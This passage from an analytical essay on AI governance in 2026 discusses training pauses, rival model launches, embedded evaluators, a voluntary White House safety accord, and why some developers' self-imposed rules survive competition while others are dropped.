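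At least one rival released a comparable system at about the time OpenAI paused. Anthropic had paused some of its own riskier training in August, but it launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's broader pause. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked that model above OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra. Google announced its new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, though with restricted access at first. These launches probably resulted from months of earlier work, so they do not show that OpenAI's pause caused anyone to speed up.

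Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed that developers coordinate the speed of progress, that governments cooperate internationally, and that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei's general aim and promised to match that commitment. Neither company promised to slow down on its own. Embedded evaluators burden a company less than a pause does, and they could make a later agreement to slow down easier to trust by giving each company some assurance about what the others were doing.

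Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Coordination adds little if every company can recognise a dangerous model and is willing to hold it back. But one company's misjudgement is enough for a dangerous model to be released, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

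Meta has nevertheless joined a weaker arrangement, a voluntary White House accord that it signed at the end of September along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The administration and the companies set dates for carrying it out at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is supposed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal controls, and a committee of its board should aim to have reviewed its compliance.

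The accord extends part of Amodei's proposal to companies that never endorsed a slowdown. But an auditor hired by a company may have less access and independence than an evaluator working inside it, and the accord has no legal penalties. It also leaves out the Chinese developers of the strongest open-weight models. OpenAI went further in California, telling the governor in October that it would support mandatory annual audits and shutdown controls, Broadband Breakfast reports. In November the state's attorney general sued the company over its testing practices, a case OpenAI calls unfair.

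### When a developer's rule survives

The rules that spread were ones that competitors could adopt while still developing and selling their models. Vetting customers for a cyber-capable model reduces sales somewhat, and admitting evaluators means giving up some secrecy, but neither makes a developer fall behind. Public attention may also push developers to tighten their rules. OpenAI strengthened its surveillance clause within days of being criticised, although the department already had its agreement with the company.

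A customer can get around a developer's rule when other suppliers are willing to sell it a similar enough product. Anthropic's limits on military use failed in this sense, because seven other companies gave the permission it had refused. A developer with a much stronger product has more bargaining power, which may be why parts of the government kept working with Anthropic on Mythos while the department was removing Claude.

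A developer is most likely to withdraw a rule when competitors can make it pointless as well as expensive. This may explain why Anthropic treated its two commitments so differently in February. A pause is meant to delay a dangerous capability, so it achieves little if others reach that capability at the same time. Refusing to let Claude direct weapons keeps Claude out of that work whatever other companies do, so Anthropic could still see a point in refusing after OpenAI had taken the contract.
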